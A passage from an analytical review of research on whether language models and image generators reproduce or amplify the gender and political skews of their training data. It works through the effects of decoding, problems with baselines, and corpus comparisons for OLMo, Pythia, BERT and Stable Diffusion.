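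Models can differ widely in how closely they match the proportions in their examples. *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025) tested two post-trained models on an artificial language, which they learned from examples in the prompt. When one ending made up 59.2% of the examples, o3-mini used it 56.7% of the time and GPT-4o only 5%. GPT-4o neither matched the proportions nor regularised towards the majority. Models may learn differently from a training corpus than from a prompt.

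### Word order as a test case

Pairs such as "men and women" provide a more direct test, because both orders are grammatical but one is usually more common. *The Role of Abstract Representations and Observed Preferences* (Houghton, Sagae and Morgan, 2025) tested whether models order English pairs by abstract rules or by the orders in their training text. According to *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the models mainly followed their training text.

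Yang and colleagues then tested how closely models match the proportions. They took 75 pairs of concepts in each of eight languages, counted both orders in large web corpora, and compared the counts with the probabilities from six open models:

model's share for "A and B" = P("A and B") / (P("A and B") + P("B and A"))

The models usually preferred the same order as the corpus, but they matched the strength of that preference less accurately. In English, their preferences were fairly close to those in the corpus. In Indonesian and Turkish, they preferred the right order for many pairs but with the wrong strength. The models' preferences also differed less between languages than the corpora do, which again suggests a pull towards the general pattern.

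Even the English match is rough. The best model's average distance from the English corpus was 0.053 on the Jensen–Shannon scale, where 0 means identical. A single pair with a share of 60% in the corpus and about 85% in the model would score roughly that. The scale measures the size of a difference but not its direction, so the average doesn't show whether the models exaggerated or weakened the preferences. The web corpora were also proxies for the models' actual training text, so some of the distance may come from differences between the proxies and that text.

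### Where the missing probability goes

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so it is hard to check how close training comes to the minimum. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, avoided this problem by using an artificial language. They trained a model on 1.5 million sentences of web text and treated its output as the language, so they could calculate the true probability of every sentence. Then they trained new models on a million sentences of that language.

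The new models gave sentences from the language too little probability, and the shortfall was greatest for rare sentences. The missing probability went to ill-formed sentences rather than to common ones. More training data reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

This failure to reach the minimum is different from exaggerating the majority, but it could still cause a little amplification. Rare sentences lose proportionally more probability, and a sentence with the less common pronoun is slightly rarer than the same sentence with the more common one. LeBrun and colleagues didn't test this, and their models were small by today's standards.

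A model's probabilities can also be compared with how people complete sentences, although this is a different baseline from the corpus. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) found that the Pythia models' probabilities correlate with how often people supply each word, but that the models distribute probability poorly among those words.

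Longer texts add another error. During training, a model always continues human text, but when it writes, it continues its own. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compared how unpredictable base models' own text was with how unpredictable human text was to the same models. The two should be equal, but the models' text became more unpredictable as it went on, probably because an occasional odd token disrupted everything after it. For Wikipedia passages and stories, models with about 70 billion parameters were hardly better than much smaller ones. At the rate of improvement Cao and colleagues estimate for such text, cutting the error to a tenth would take ten billion times as much data.

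So base models err towards too much variety, rather than always choosing the majority. Much of that variety is incoherence, though, and it doesn't necessarily bring the shares of men and women closer to even. Its indirect effect may be more important, because people keep long texts coherent by using decoding settings that suppress unlikely tokens, and those settings favour the majority.

### What temperature does to a 60:40 split

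Temperature, written T, changes the probability p of each possible token i as follows:

new probability of i = pᵢ^(1/T) / (sum of pⱼ^(1/T) over all tokens j)

At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so a 60:40 split becomes 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. The table shows the effect on three splits:

| Model's own probabilities | T = 0.7 | T = 0.5 | Always the likeliest token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
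| 60:40 | 64:36 | 69:31 | 100:0 |
| 75:25 | 83:17 | 90:10 | 100:0 |
| 90:10 | 96:4 | 99:1 | 100:0 |

Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, makes the same hard choice as the classifier. A model whose probabilities match its corpus exactly then writes "she" every time, although the corpus does so only 60% of the time. Sampling at a temperature above 1 makes the split more even, so at T = 1.5 the 60:40 split becomes 57:43.

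With two options, sampling at temperature T raises the odds to the power 1/T, which multiplies the log-odds by 1/T and adds no shift towards either option. If most occupations in the corpus lean male, a temperature below 1 still moves the average towards men.

Another common rule, top-p sampling, keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold such as 90%. A 60:40 split between two words stays the same because both are needed to reach 90%, but a 92:8 split becomes 100:0. Top-p sampling can therefore leave moderate skews unchanged and remove rare alternatives.

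### From one token to a whole text

These figures apply to a single choice between two tokens, but a text involves many choices. If a story's first sentence names the cook Maria, that name settles the cook's gender, so "she" is nearly certain from then on and changing the temperature has little effect on the pronoun.

Lowering the sampling temperature (T) can even shrink a majority, because it favours the likeliest tokens, and these may belong to the smaller group. Suppose a model naming a cook gives six women's names a probability of 10% each and two men's names 20% each, so that 60% of its cooks are women at T = 1. The share of women falls to 53% at T = 0.7 and 43% at T = 0.5, and greedy decoding always picks a man's name.

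Effects can also accumulate across sentences. If each sentence in a nine-sentence essay independently has a 60% probability of supporting a policy, about 73% of such essays contain more supporting than opposing sentences. At T = 0.5, the probability for each sentence rises 9 points to 69%, while the share of mostly supportive essays rises 16 points to 89%. Real sentences depend on each other, so the actual effect could be larger or smaller. Researchers have to measure it on whole texts, because the formula for one token can't predict even its direction.

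### Prompts unlike the corpus

Most prompts never occur in the corpus word for word, so the model has no exact frequency to copy and must generalise from similar passages. This should work better when there are many of them. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) supports this indirectly. Across eight benchmarks, models trained on three different web corpora scored higher where the benchmark's word frequencies were closer to those of the corpus. But these scores measure correct answers, so they provide little evidence about whether models reproduce the corpus's proportions.

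Forced-choice questions are a harder case, because a base model may not continue them with any of the options. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) gave models sentences about someone drawing a marble from a bag, with the number of marbles of each of two colours stated. The eight base models put only 30 to 54% of their probability on the two colours.

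The same problem can arise with political questionnaires. If a base model assigns a 20% probability to "agree", 10% to "disagree" and 70% to everything else, a researcher who counts only those two answers will report a 67:33 split in favour. That split covers only 30% of what the model would have written, and the rest might lean the other way.

Post-trained models usually put much more probability on the options, but they often divide it badly. With 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7%, when 50.2% would have been right. Lovering and colleagues also found that GPT-4o mini often picked whichever option came first, and Llama 3.1 8B whichever came second. In a questionnaire that always lists "agree" first, either habit would look like an opinion. The marble test shows that an extreme split in a forced choice can have causes other than the training text, though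 it doesn't measure skew inherited from a corpus, since the prompt determines the right answer.

### Confidence about gender

The reproduction argument depends on calibration to the corpus, meaning that the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. Studies of calibration often use another standard. *The Confidence Trap* (Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma, 2026), for example, compared six open models' probabilities for "he" and "she" with human judgements of which pronoun fits the stereotype. It used the probabilities directly, so no decoding rule affected the results.

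One of their three datasets, GenderLex, has 838 sentences that end in a pronoun, such as one about a lawyer whose case "was won by him". Annotators labelled each sentence as stereotypically male or female, and a model's answer counted as correct if it matched the label. The researchers grouped the answers by the model's confidence, took the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averaged the gaps. The result, called the expected calibration error, was lowest for GPT-J-6B, at 0.076, and highest for Gemma-2-9B, at 0.327. The other four models had errors between 0.085 and 0.161.

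A model can exaggerate the skew of its corpus and still have a low calibration error. Suppose the corpus uses "he" in 60% of sentences about each of several occupations, and annotators label all of those occupations male. A model that copies the corpus is 60% confident and matches the labels every time, so its calibration error is 0.40. A model that exaggerates the skew to 99% has an error of 0.01. The second model looks better calibrated because the labels record only the stereotype.

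Sabir and colleagues write in their introduction that models can amplify stereotypes, but they didn't compare any model with its training text. They suggest that GPT-J-6B did well because its developers filtered its training data less. That is possible, but the six models differ in too many other ways to tell.

On another dataset, WinoBias, Gemma-2-9B's calibration error was 0.067 for sentences labelled male and 0.895 for those labelled female. A model would get figures like these if it were almost certain of "he" whatever the occupation. This would be a general shift towards men, like that of the image classifier that answered "man" too often on COCO, rather than an exaggeration of each occupation's stereotype.

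## Gender and occupation: comparing open corpora with model output

The calibration errors that Sabir and colleagues measured don't show whether a model copies the skew in its training text or exaggerates it, because they include no count of that text. Gender and occupation are unusually easy to count, since a program can search a corpus for occupation names and gendered English pronouns.

### Word vectors trained on Wikipedia

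Researchers made this comparison early on with word vectors, an older technique that represents each word as a list of numbers. A program sets the numbers so that words with similar neighbours in the corpus get similar lists. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, examined vectors trained on Wikipedia, using a method whose vectors approximately encode how often each pair of words occurs together. If the encoding were exact, a word's position on the line from "woman" to "man" would equal

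c × ln( P(word | "man") / P(word | "woman") )

Here P(word | "man") is the probability of finding the word near "man", and c is a scaling factor that is the same for every word. This puts the corpus and the vectors on one scale, so a gap between them comes from the model. The researchers averaged over ten pairs of gendered words, including "he" and "she", and gave male associations a positive sign. A word doesn't count as male just because the corpus mentions men more often. "Doctor" leans slightly female in Wikipedia on this measure.

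The table gives the average strength of the association, ignoring its direction:

| Words | Number of words | In the corpus | In the vectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gendered by definition, such as "queen" | 164 | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| Stereotyped, such as "nurse" | 68 | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| Neutral, drawn at random | 200 | 0.125 | 0.119 |

On average, the gender association of the neutral words hardly changed between the corpus and the model output, while that of the stereotyped words nearly doubled. Individual words varied a lot. The association grew more than fivefold for "nurse", from −0.190 to −1.047, but weakened for "doctor", from −0.135 to −0.059. For "architect" it changed sign, from −0.063 to 0.162, and this reversal counts as amplification because the averages ignore direction.

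The scaling factor c depends on two constants that Ethayarajh and colleagues had to estimate. A wrong estimate would multiply the corpus figures of all three groups by roughly the same number, so it can't explain why the groups differ. The choice of words is a bigger worry, because the stereotyped words came from a published list of analogies, such as "man is to woman as doctor is to nurse", that earlier researchers had found in word vectors. Such a list probably favours words whose vectors are strongly gendered.

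Ethayarajh and colleagues offer indirect association as the explanation. "Toronto" and "Melbourne" get similar vectors because they share many neighbours, whether or not they appear together. In the same way, "king" ends up closer to "man" than their joint appearances justify, because the indirect association adds to the direct one. Resnik describes the same kind of indirect association in language models.

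Some earlier claims about bias in word vectors rely on a weaker measure. The most common test, WEAT, compares how close two sets of words lie to male and female words. Ethayarajh and colleagues showed that WEAT can give opposite, highly statistically significant results depending on which gendered words are used. It classified "door" as more male than "curtain" when the gendered words were "masculine" and "feminine", but as more female when they were "man" and "woman".

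Even with a sound measure of word vectors, researchers can infer little about how often a language model will write "she". They have to count how often the word appears in the model's output.

### Three million texts about 220 occupations

Thaler and colleagues made this comparison for OLMo 7B, a model trained on 2.46 trillion tokens from Dolma. Searching the whole corpus was impractical, so they retrieved up to 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and counted gendered words in the sentences that named the occupation. They also tested two post-trained versions: OLMo 7B SFT, which had further training on example answers, and OLMo 7B Instruct, which had preference training on top of that.

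The researchers wrote 23 prompts for the base model. Thirteen are neutral, such as "On a typical day, the nurse", five are flattering, and five are unflattering, such as "The negligent nurse fails at". They ran each prompt under four decoding settings: plain sampling at temperature 1, sampling at temperature 0.7, top-p sampling with a threshold of 90%, and sampling from only the 40 most likely tokens. Generating 50 texts for each combination produced about a million texts per model and three million in total. They counted a text as female if it contained female words and no male ones, counted it as male in the opposite case, and discarded the rest.

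| | Average distance from an even split, in points | Average change in women's share from Dolma, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dolma | 25 | |
| OLMo 7B (base model) | 35 | −8.5 |
| OLMo 7B SFT | 21 | +10.5 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | 25 | +27.1 |

A distance of 25 points from an even split means 75:25, so the typical occupation went from about 75:25 in the corpus to 85:15 in the base model's output. Men usually have the larger share, since only 28 of the 220 occupations lean female in Dolma.

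Decoding can't fully explain the amplification, although lower temperatures do exaggerate majorities. Thaler and colleagues report amplification at every decoding setting, including plain sampling, which draws tokens from the model's own probabilities. They also found that decoding and prompt type (neutral, flattering or unflattering) together explain less than 3% of the variance in women's share.

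That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the variance comes from differences between occupations, such as nurses and welders, which make any other effect look small. Suppose women's share varies across occupations with a standard deviation of 20 points, and one of the four decoding settings lowers it by 6 points in every occupation. Decoding would then explain less than 2% of the variance, even though 6 points is most of the 8.5-point change in the base model.

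### A shift with some stretch

An average change in women's share can hide a stretch, in which male-dominated occupations become more male and female-dominated ones more female, because the opposing changes can cancel out. Thaler and colleagues also break their results down into 22 occupational sectors, which helps to distinguish a stretch from a shift in one direction. They give each sector's distance from an even split, and the direction follows from how that distance changed. The percentages below are derived this way, and the changes are in percentage points relative to Dolma.

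| Sector | Women in Dolma | Base model | SFT | Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal care and service | 58% | −5.6 | +3.4 | +18.2 |
| Cleaning | 52% | +2.7 | +11.2 | +29.3 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 41% | −12.6 | +19.1 | +37.0 |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 29% | −15.7 | +5.5 | +24.4 |
| Installation and repair | 23% | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |
| Computing and mathematics | 18% | −5.7 | +18.5 | +46.6 |
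| Construction and extraction | 13% | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |

In the base model, 21 of the 22 sectors moved towards men. The exception was cleaning, whose small female lean grew. Personal care is the clearest sign of a shift towards men, because it leans female in Dolma and amplification alone would have made it more female.

A straight line fitted to all 22 sectors has a slope of about 1.15, with a standard error of 0.07. For a sector that is evenly split in the corpus, it predicts about 46% women in the output, a shift of roughly 4 points towards men. Because the slope is above 1, the output probably also widens the differences between sectors slightly. In construction and computing, the two most male sectors, the share of women falls less than the line predicts. In construction it falls from 13% to 6 or 7%, while the line predicts about 3%.

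These sector figures hide differences between occupations. Cleaning has only four occupations on the list, and one of them, homemaker, is 84.8% female in Dolma. Yet the sector as a whole is within 2 points of an even split, so male-leaning occupations must offset the female-leaning ones.

The overall averages are another hint of a stretch. Women lost 8.5 points, so if every occupation had moved towards men, the average distance from an even split could have grown by at most 8.5 points. It grew by 10, or at least 9 after allowing for rounding. If both averages weight the texts equally, some occupations must have become more female, at least under some prompts. The article's statement that the base model "de-amplifies women across all occupations" is therefore too strong.

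A general shift towards men resembles the error of the COCO classifier that predicted "man" too often. The shift could also arise if the model gave rare occupations the gender proportions of common ones, which are mostly male in Dolma.

### What the tuned models did

The Instruct model reversed the skew in Dolma and over-represented women in most occupations. In computing and mathematics, women's share rose from 18% to about 65%. Dolma and the Instruct model are both 25 points from an even split, so comparing only those distances would make the model appear to reproduce the skew.

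The model can't have copied this female majority from the data used to tune it. In the example answers for the SFT version, 61% of the gendered words near occupations are male. Thaler and colleagues also checked the preference data, which pairs an accepted answer with a rejected one for each question. Both sets of answers lean male, with an average imbalance of 12.8% in the accepted answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. The researchers suggest that the rejected answers pushed the model away from stereotypes.

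This is plausible because preference training makes accepted answers more probable relative to rejected ones, rather than training the model to match the proportions in the data. If female words are more common in the accepted answers than in the rejected ones, training can keep raising their probability past their share in either set. No one has shown that this happened here, since the experiment didn't repeat the preference training with balanced answers.

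The ranking of occupations by share of women changed less than the average share did. Construction and repair gained far fewer women than computing did, so the stereotype of manual work as men's work partly persisted despite a large overall shift toward women.

The base model was also prompted with unfinished sentences, because it couldn't answer questions coherently, while the tuned models received requests such as "Describe a specific person" with a given occupation. Even the same model may produce a different mix of genders when asked for a personal profile than when completing a sentence about a day at work, so the gap between the base and tuned models can't be attributed to training alone. The comparison between SFT and Instruct avoids this problem because both received the same prompts.

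### Differences between the two counts

Thaler and colleagues kept only the model outputs that mention a single gender, which can make a model seem to amplify a skew it merely copies. Suppose a model writes texts with two gendered words each, and each word independently has a 30% chance of being female, as in the corpus. Both words are female in 9% of the texts and male in 49%. The other 42% are mixed and are excluded. Female texts then make up 9/58 of the remainder, or about 16%, even though the model reproduced the corpus's 30% exactly.

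That is the same change in the odds that a temperature of 0.5 would cause. The real effect is surely smaller, because most gendered words in a short text refer to the same person. The effect also only exaggerates existing skews, so it can't explain why personal care moved towards men.

The score also excludes texts without gendered words. If a model writes about engineers 100 times and uses only male words in 30 texts, only female words in 10 and neither in 60, its score is 25% women. The score describes only the texts that reveal a gender, which may be unusual. Tuned models may differ from base models in how often they avoid gendered words, which would make their scores harder to compare.

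In the corpus, a gendered word in the same sentence as an occupation often refers to someone else. "His doctor told him to rest" adds male words to the count for doctors, but those words refer to the patient. Such sentences move the gender ratio for every occupation towards the overall ratio of male to female words in the corpus. The prompts make the worker the subject, so the pronouns that follow more often refer to that person. A model could then look more stereotyped than Dolma because the Dolma counts include more words about other people.

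Some of the occupation names on the list are also ambiguous, including "model", "conductor", "principal" and "producer". A corpus search for "model" returns sentences about cars and statistics as well as people, but the prompt "I hired a model who is" nearly always produces text about a person.

### When the prompt asks for a different kind of text

A prompt can also elicit text that resembles only one part of the corpus. Suppose news makes up 90% of the passages about engineers and fiction the other 10%, and women are 20% of the engineers in news and 10% in fiction. Over the whole corpus, women are 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 10% = 19% of engineers. If a prompt elicits fiction, a model that copies its corpus perfectly will make 10% of its engineers women. A comparison with the corpus average would count the 9-point difference as amplification, even though the model only matched the share of women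 in the corpus's fiction.

The mistake can also hide amplification. If women were 18% of engineers in the news and 28% in fiction, the corpus average would still be 19%. A model that wrote fiction in which 19% of engineers were women would appear to match the corpus, even though that share is 9 points lower than in the fiction it was trained on.

In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) found that such mismatches account for most of the apparent amplification in Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from written prompts. Its training data, LAION, is a public collection of captioned pictures from the web. For each of 62 occupations, they compared 500 training pictures whose captions named the occupation with 500 generated pictures for each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They used a separate program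 to classify the gender of the person in each picture.

Their measure is the change in distance from an even split, so it detects a stretch. It leaves out occupations whose majority changed. They first took training pictures at random, then chose captions more like the prompts, and finally used the captions themselves as prompts:

| Training captions | Prompts | Average amplification, in points |
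| --- | --- | --- |
| Random sample | The four fixed prompts | 12.57 |
| Random sample, without gender words | The four fixed prompts | 8.66 |
| Most similar to the prompt | The four fixed prompts | 6.76 |
| Most similar, without gender words | The four fixed prompts | 4.35 |
| Random sample | The captions themselves | 0.68 |
| Random sample, without gender words | The captions themselves | 2.05 |

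Gender words in captions affect the comparison because people tend to mention a person's gender when it is unexpected. Captions included the gender of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. If, say, 20% of all the mechanics were women, removing the captions that mention gender would leave only 10% women. The fixed prompts contain no gender words, so captions without them are the fairer comparison. Women made up 10% of the engineers in the generated pictures and 25% in the full training sample, but also 10% in the training pictures whose captions had no gender words.

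Choosing captions similar to the prompt removes other differences between the training data and the model's output. "President" in the training data often means the president of a company or a sports association, while the model usually drew a head of state. The captions closest to the prompt also mostly described heads of state.

The result of 0.68 is less impressive than it seems because more than half of the captions state the gender and the model followed them 98% of the time, which almost guarantees a match. Captions without gender words are the better test, and their amplification of 2.05 still differs significantly from zero. Matching prompts to similar captions without gender words cut amplification from 10.24 to 1.11 for "A photo of the face of", but only from 17.57 to 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". Seshadri and colleagues conclude that part of the amplification remains unexplained.

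The same problem very likely affects the OLMo results. A phrase such as "female mechanic" in Dolma probably counts as a female association, since the equivalent list of male words includes "male". But the prompt "The mechanic works" already mentions the mechanic without that adjective, so the model can't use the phrase there. A prompt like "On a typical day, the mechanic" also suggests a profile or a story, while much of a web corpus is other kinds of text.

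If matching removed the same fraction of the change as it did with similar captions for Stable Diffusion, about 3 of the 8.5 points would remain. This is only an illustration, because the two measures differ and Stable Diffusion, unlike OLMo, relies on a separately trained text encoder with its own skews.

For a closer test, researchers could take passages about an occupation from the corpus, cut each one just before its first gendered word, and have the base model continue it many times. Passages held out of training would be best, because the model couldn't have memorised them. If the continuations used the majority gender more often than the original passages did, that would show amplification that prompt mismatch can't explain, since both would share the same openings.

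The output is still skewed despite the mismatch. People who ask for a picture of an engineer mostly write short prompts, and 10% of the engineers they get are women, whichever baseline is right. But the mismatch does change how we explain the skew. If the model accurately reproduces one part of its data, developers can change that part. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to resemble the prompts people use.

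### Changing the pronouns during training

All of these comparisons are observational, so something other than the gender proportions could explain why a corpus and a model agree or differ. Biderman and colleagues changed the proportions directly. They took four Pythia models (70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters) as saved before the last 7% of training, then repeated those 21 billion tokens with the same data in the same order, but with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion model, they also repeated the last 21%, or 63 billion tokens.

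This design isolates the effect of the pronouns. Two different corpora would also differ in topic, style and much else, and even the order of the data may affect a model's bias.

Two tests measured stereotyping in the models. In the first, based on WinoBias, a sentence mentions two occupations and the model chooses "him" or "her" for one of them. The score is the share of answers that match the stereotype, and 50% counts as no bias. In the second, based on the English part of CrowS-Pairs, the score is the share of sentence pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence.

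The pronoun swap reduced the stereotyping score on both tests for every retrained model. On WinoBias, the largest model went from favouring stereotypical answers to favouring anti-stereotypical ones. Its general ability to predict text declined only slightly. This is strong evidence that the proportions of pronouns in a corpus affect a model's gender bias.

The result is less informative about how large that effect is. The WinoBias test records only the more probable pronoun, so a model that moves from 51:49 to 49:51 reverses its answer. A score near 50% is also ambiguous. If half of the sentences are stereotypically female, a model that always answers "her" scores 50%, which the test counts as no bias. Replacing every masculine pronoun would probably push a model toward always answering "her". That can't fully explain why the largest model scored below 50%, though, because always answering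 "her" would give exactly 50% on such a set.

The experiment also raises a problem for corpus baselines. Suppose masculine pronouns were 75% of the total before the swap. Removing them from the last 7% of training lowers their share over the whole run only to about 70%, so a model that weighted all its training text equally should hardly change. If late training text counts for more, as the reversal suggests, then an average over the whole corpus is the wrong baseline for a model whose data changes during training. For example, a model trained on a corpus with 30% women overall but 20% in its final part could produce 20% women without any amplification.

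### Bigger models, different corpora

The two Pythia tests differ on the effect of model size. On CrowS-Pairs, the larger models were more biased before the swap, which Biderman and colleagues attribute to these models' greater ability to learn correlations in the corpus. On WinoBias, they suggest that larger models are less stereotyped because these models can learn more complex relations between occupations and pronouns.

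Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*, found that the effect of model size can depend on the corpus. They trained BERT, which predicts missing words, in four sizes from 11 million to 110 million parameters. They trained each size separately on English Wikipedia, on CC-100 (English text from a large web crawl), and on both in alternation, for a total of twelve models.

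For 28 occupations, they measured how strongly each model preferred one pronoun in sentences such as "she is a nurse":

gap = ln( p(she) / π(she) ) − ln( p(he) / π(he) )

Here p is the pronoun's probability when the sentence names the occupation, and π is its probability when the occupation is hidden. Dividing by π removes the model's general preference for "he", so the gap measures how far occupations differ from the model's default. It can detect whether a model widens the differences between occupations, but not whether it shifts all of them towards men.

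With Wikipedia as the corpus, the gaps grew slightly as the models got larger. With CC-100 they appeared to shrink, and when both corpora were used there was no consistent trend. "Nurse", "yoga teacher" and "software engineer" had unusually large gaps across the models.

To find out why, Ali and colleagues compared how often each occupation appears with each gender's pronouns in Wikipedia and CC-100. "Professor" was significantly more associated with masculine pronouns in Wikipedia. "Teacher" was more associated with masculine pronouns in Wikipedia and with feminine ones in CC-100. "Nurse" was more associated with feminine pronouns in CC-100, so Wikipedia was not more stereotyped for every occupation. Most other differences were too small to be significant.

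These trends fit with larger models matching the proportions in their training text more closely. If Wikipedia has the stronger gender associations, a small model trained on it that hasn't fully learned them will show gaps that are too small, and a larger one will show bigger gaps without exceeding those in the corpus. A small model trained on CC-100 might rely too much on crude associations, and a larger one might lose some of them. But amplification could produce the same trends, and Ali and colleagues can't rule it out because they compared the corpora with each other and the models with each other, without measuring any model and its own corpus on the same scale.

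A second test came closer to comparing the models with their training text. It covered about 50 identity groups, such as elderly, deaf and Muslim people. The models filled in the blank in sentences about each group, and a separate program rated how negative the results were. The same program rated sentences about these groups in the two training corpora, CC-100 and Wikipedia. For nearly every group, CC-100 was more negative than Wikipedia, and models trained on CC-100 were more negative than models trained on Wikipedia. Larger models were generally more negative regardless of corpus. The ratings can't show whether any model was more negative than its corpus, because the short template sentences are too different from ordinary web sentences.

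Results from BERT are also weak evidence about current models. BERT fills in blanks instead of writing text, its largest version here is about a sixtieth the size of OLMo 7B, and each of the twelve models trained for only 8,000 steps. Even the largest may still have been learning the proportions of its corpus when training stopped.

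## Political and moral positions: comparing open corpora with model answers

Counting "he" and "she" near the word "nurse" can measure gender skew in a corpus, but no list of words reliably shows whether a document supports a wealth tax. Measuring political skew requires judging each document, and there are far too many for people to read, so researchers use language models as judges. They usually measure a model's own position by asking it questions. The two methods produce different errors, some of which look like amplification.

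Ceron and colleagues applied both methods to OLMo 3 (7 billion parameters), Falcon2 (11 billion) and Pythia (12 billion), which they chose because their training corpora don't overlap. They randomly sampled the data for pretraining (the next-token prediction stage), leaving out code, mathematics and non-English documents. For OLMo 3 they also examined two sets of post-training data, one of example answers and one of preference judgements for direct preference optimization (DPO).

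Two mid-sized language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, labelled each document left, right or neutral. "Neutral" covers both centrist and non-political documents. If only one model labelled a document left or right, that label was used. If one labelled it left and the other right, Gemma's label was used.

| Training data | Documents labelled | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
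| Dolma 3 (OLMo 3, first 90% of pretraining computation) | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (OLMo 3, last 10%) | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon2) | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| OLMo 3 example answers | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| OLMo 3 preference data | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

The post-training data contains less political text than the pretraining data, but that text leans further left. Only 523 of the sampled example answers were labelled right-leaning. The ratio for the preference data is harder to interpret, because a left-leaning text there may be a rejected answer, which DPO makes the model less likely to produce.

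The ratio for a whole corpus also hides differences between topics. In Dolma 3, the 20 most common topics in left-leaning documents and the 20 most common in right-leaning documents had 16 topics in common. Gender equality and racism on social media were among the topics that appeared only on the left-leaning list, while Christianity and tax legislation appeared only on the right-leaning one. The ratio for all of Dolma 3 is therefore the wrong baseline for judging a model's answer to a question about the church.

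Ceron and colleagues checked their result against the documents' web addresses. Left-leaning US news outlets supplied 1.09% of the documents in Dolma 3, and right-leaning ones supplied 0.20%. This is weaker support than it seems, because 74 of the 94 outlets on their list lean left. If every outlet had supplied the same number of documents, 79% would have come from left-leaning ones. The actual share was 84.6% in Dolma 3 and 79.9% in Dolmino 3.

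### How labelling errors change the ratio

The 95% confidence interval for Dolma 3's ratio is narrow, from 1.73 to 1.82, but it accounts only for sampling error. Labelling errors could change the ratio much more.

Ceron and colleagues tested their two-model classifier on US news articles that people had already labelled. It found 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones, shares known as the classifier's recall. It therefore missed more of the left. If it missed documents in Dolma 3 at the same rates and made no other errors, the true ratio would be

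1.77 × 0.75 / 0.59 = 2.25

A second test used documents from Dolma itself, where recall was 81% for the left and 89% for the right. Those figures give a corrected ratio of 1.94.

The classifier also makes the opposite error and labels neutral documents as political. These false positives matter because neutral documents are so numerous. Out of every 10,000 documents in Dolma 3, the classifier labelled 384 left and 217 right, so even a small error rate among the other 9,000 or more would make up a large part of both counts. The table removes an assumed number of false positives and then applies the recall from the news test:

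| False positives per 10,000 documents | True left | True right | True ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 651 | 289 | 2.25 |
| 100, half labelled left and half right | 566 | 223 | 2.54 |
| 100, all labelled left | 481 | 289 | 1.66 |
| 100, all labelled right | 651 | 156 | 4.17 |
| 200, all labelled left | 312 | 289 | 1.08 |

One hundred false positives is an error rate of about 1% among neutral documents. In the news test the rate was 14%. It must be much lower for ordinary web text, since the classifier labelled only 6% of Dolma 3 as left- or right-leaning, and the neutral documents in these datasets include a lot of casual conversation, programming exercises and arithmetic. But nobody has measured the rate there, because the test with Dolma documents included only left-leaning and right-leaning ones.

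The classifier's instructions could make such errors favour one side. They list "estate tax" as a left-leaning term and "death tax" as a right-leaning one. "Estate tax" is the ordinary legal name, so the classifier might label a plain guide to inheritance as left-leaning. It is unknown whether this happened often enough to matter.

Suppose people read a model's political articles, sort them without error, and find 2.25 left-leaning articles for every right-leaning one, or 69% left. The classifier measured a ratio of 1.77 for the corpus, or 64% left, so the model seems to amplify the skew by 5 points. But if the classifier's recall was the only source of error in that measurement, the true figure for the corpus is also 69%, and the model only reproduces the skew.

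Using the same classifier on the corpus and the model's articles doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because recall depends on the kind of text. Suppose the corpus resembles the news test and the model's articles resemble the documents from Dolma, with a true ratio of 2.25 in both. The measured ratio would be 1.77 for the corpus and 2.25 × 0.81 / 0.89 = 2.05 for the model, which would look like amplification even though the true ratios are equal.

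### Eight policies and one correlation

To compare the corpora with the models, Ceron and colleagues switched from left-right labels to positions on eight policies. They used GPT-5.4 mini to classify whether each political document supported or opposed each policy. This second step can also remove some false positives, since a guide to inheritance law, for example, may take no side on any of the eight.

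The study tested the models on 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries, such as one proposing free childcare for at least three days a week. It used six versions of each statement, combined each version with 12 sets of instructions, and sampled 30 answers to every combination at temperature 1, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement.

An appendix to the article counts the supporting and opposing documents for RefinedWeb, the Pile and the data for OLMo 2, an earlier model in the OLMo family. The counts give these stance scores, on the scale from −1 to 1:

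| Policy | RefinedWeb | The Pile | OLMo 2 pretraining | OLMo 2 example answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More environmental protection | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Liberal society (civil and minority rights) | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| Larger welfare state | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Open foreign policy | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| Restrictive migration policy | −0.09 | −0.07 | −0.17 | −0.67 |
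| Law and order | −0.13 | −0.16 | −0.15 | −0.39 |
| Restrictive financial policy | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.56 | −0.53 |
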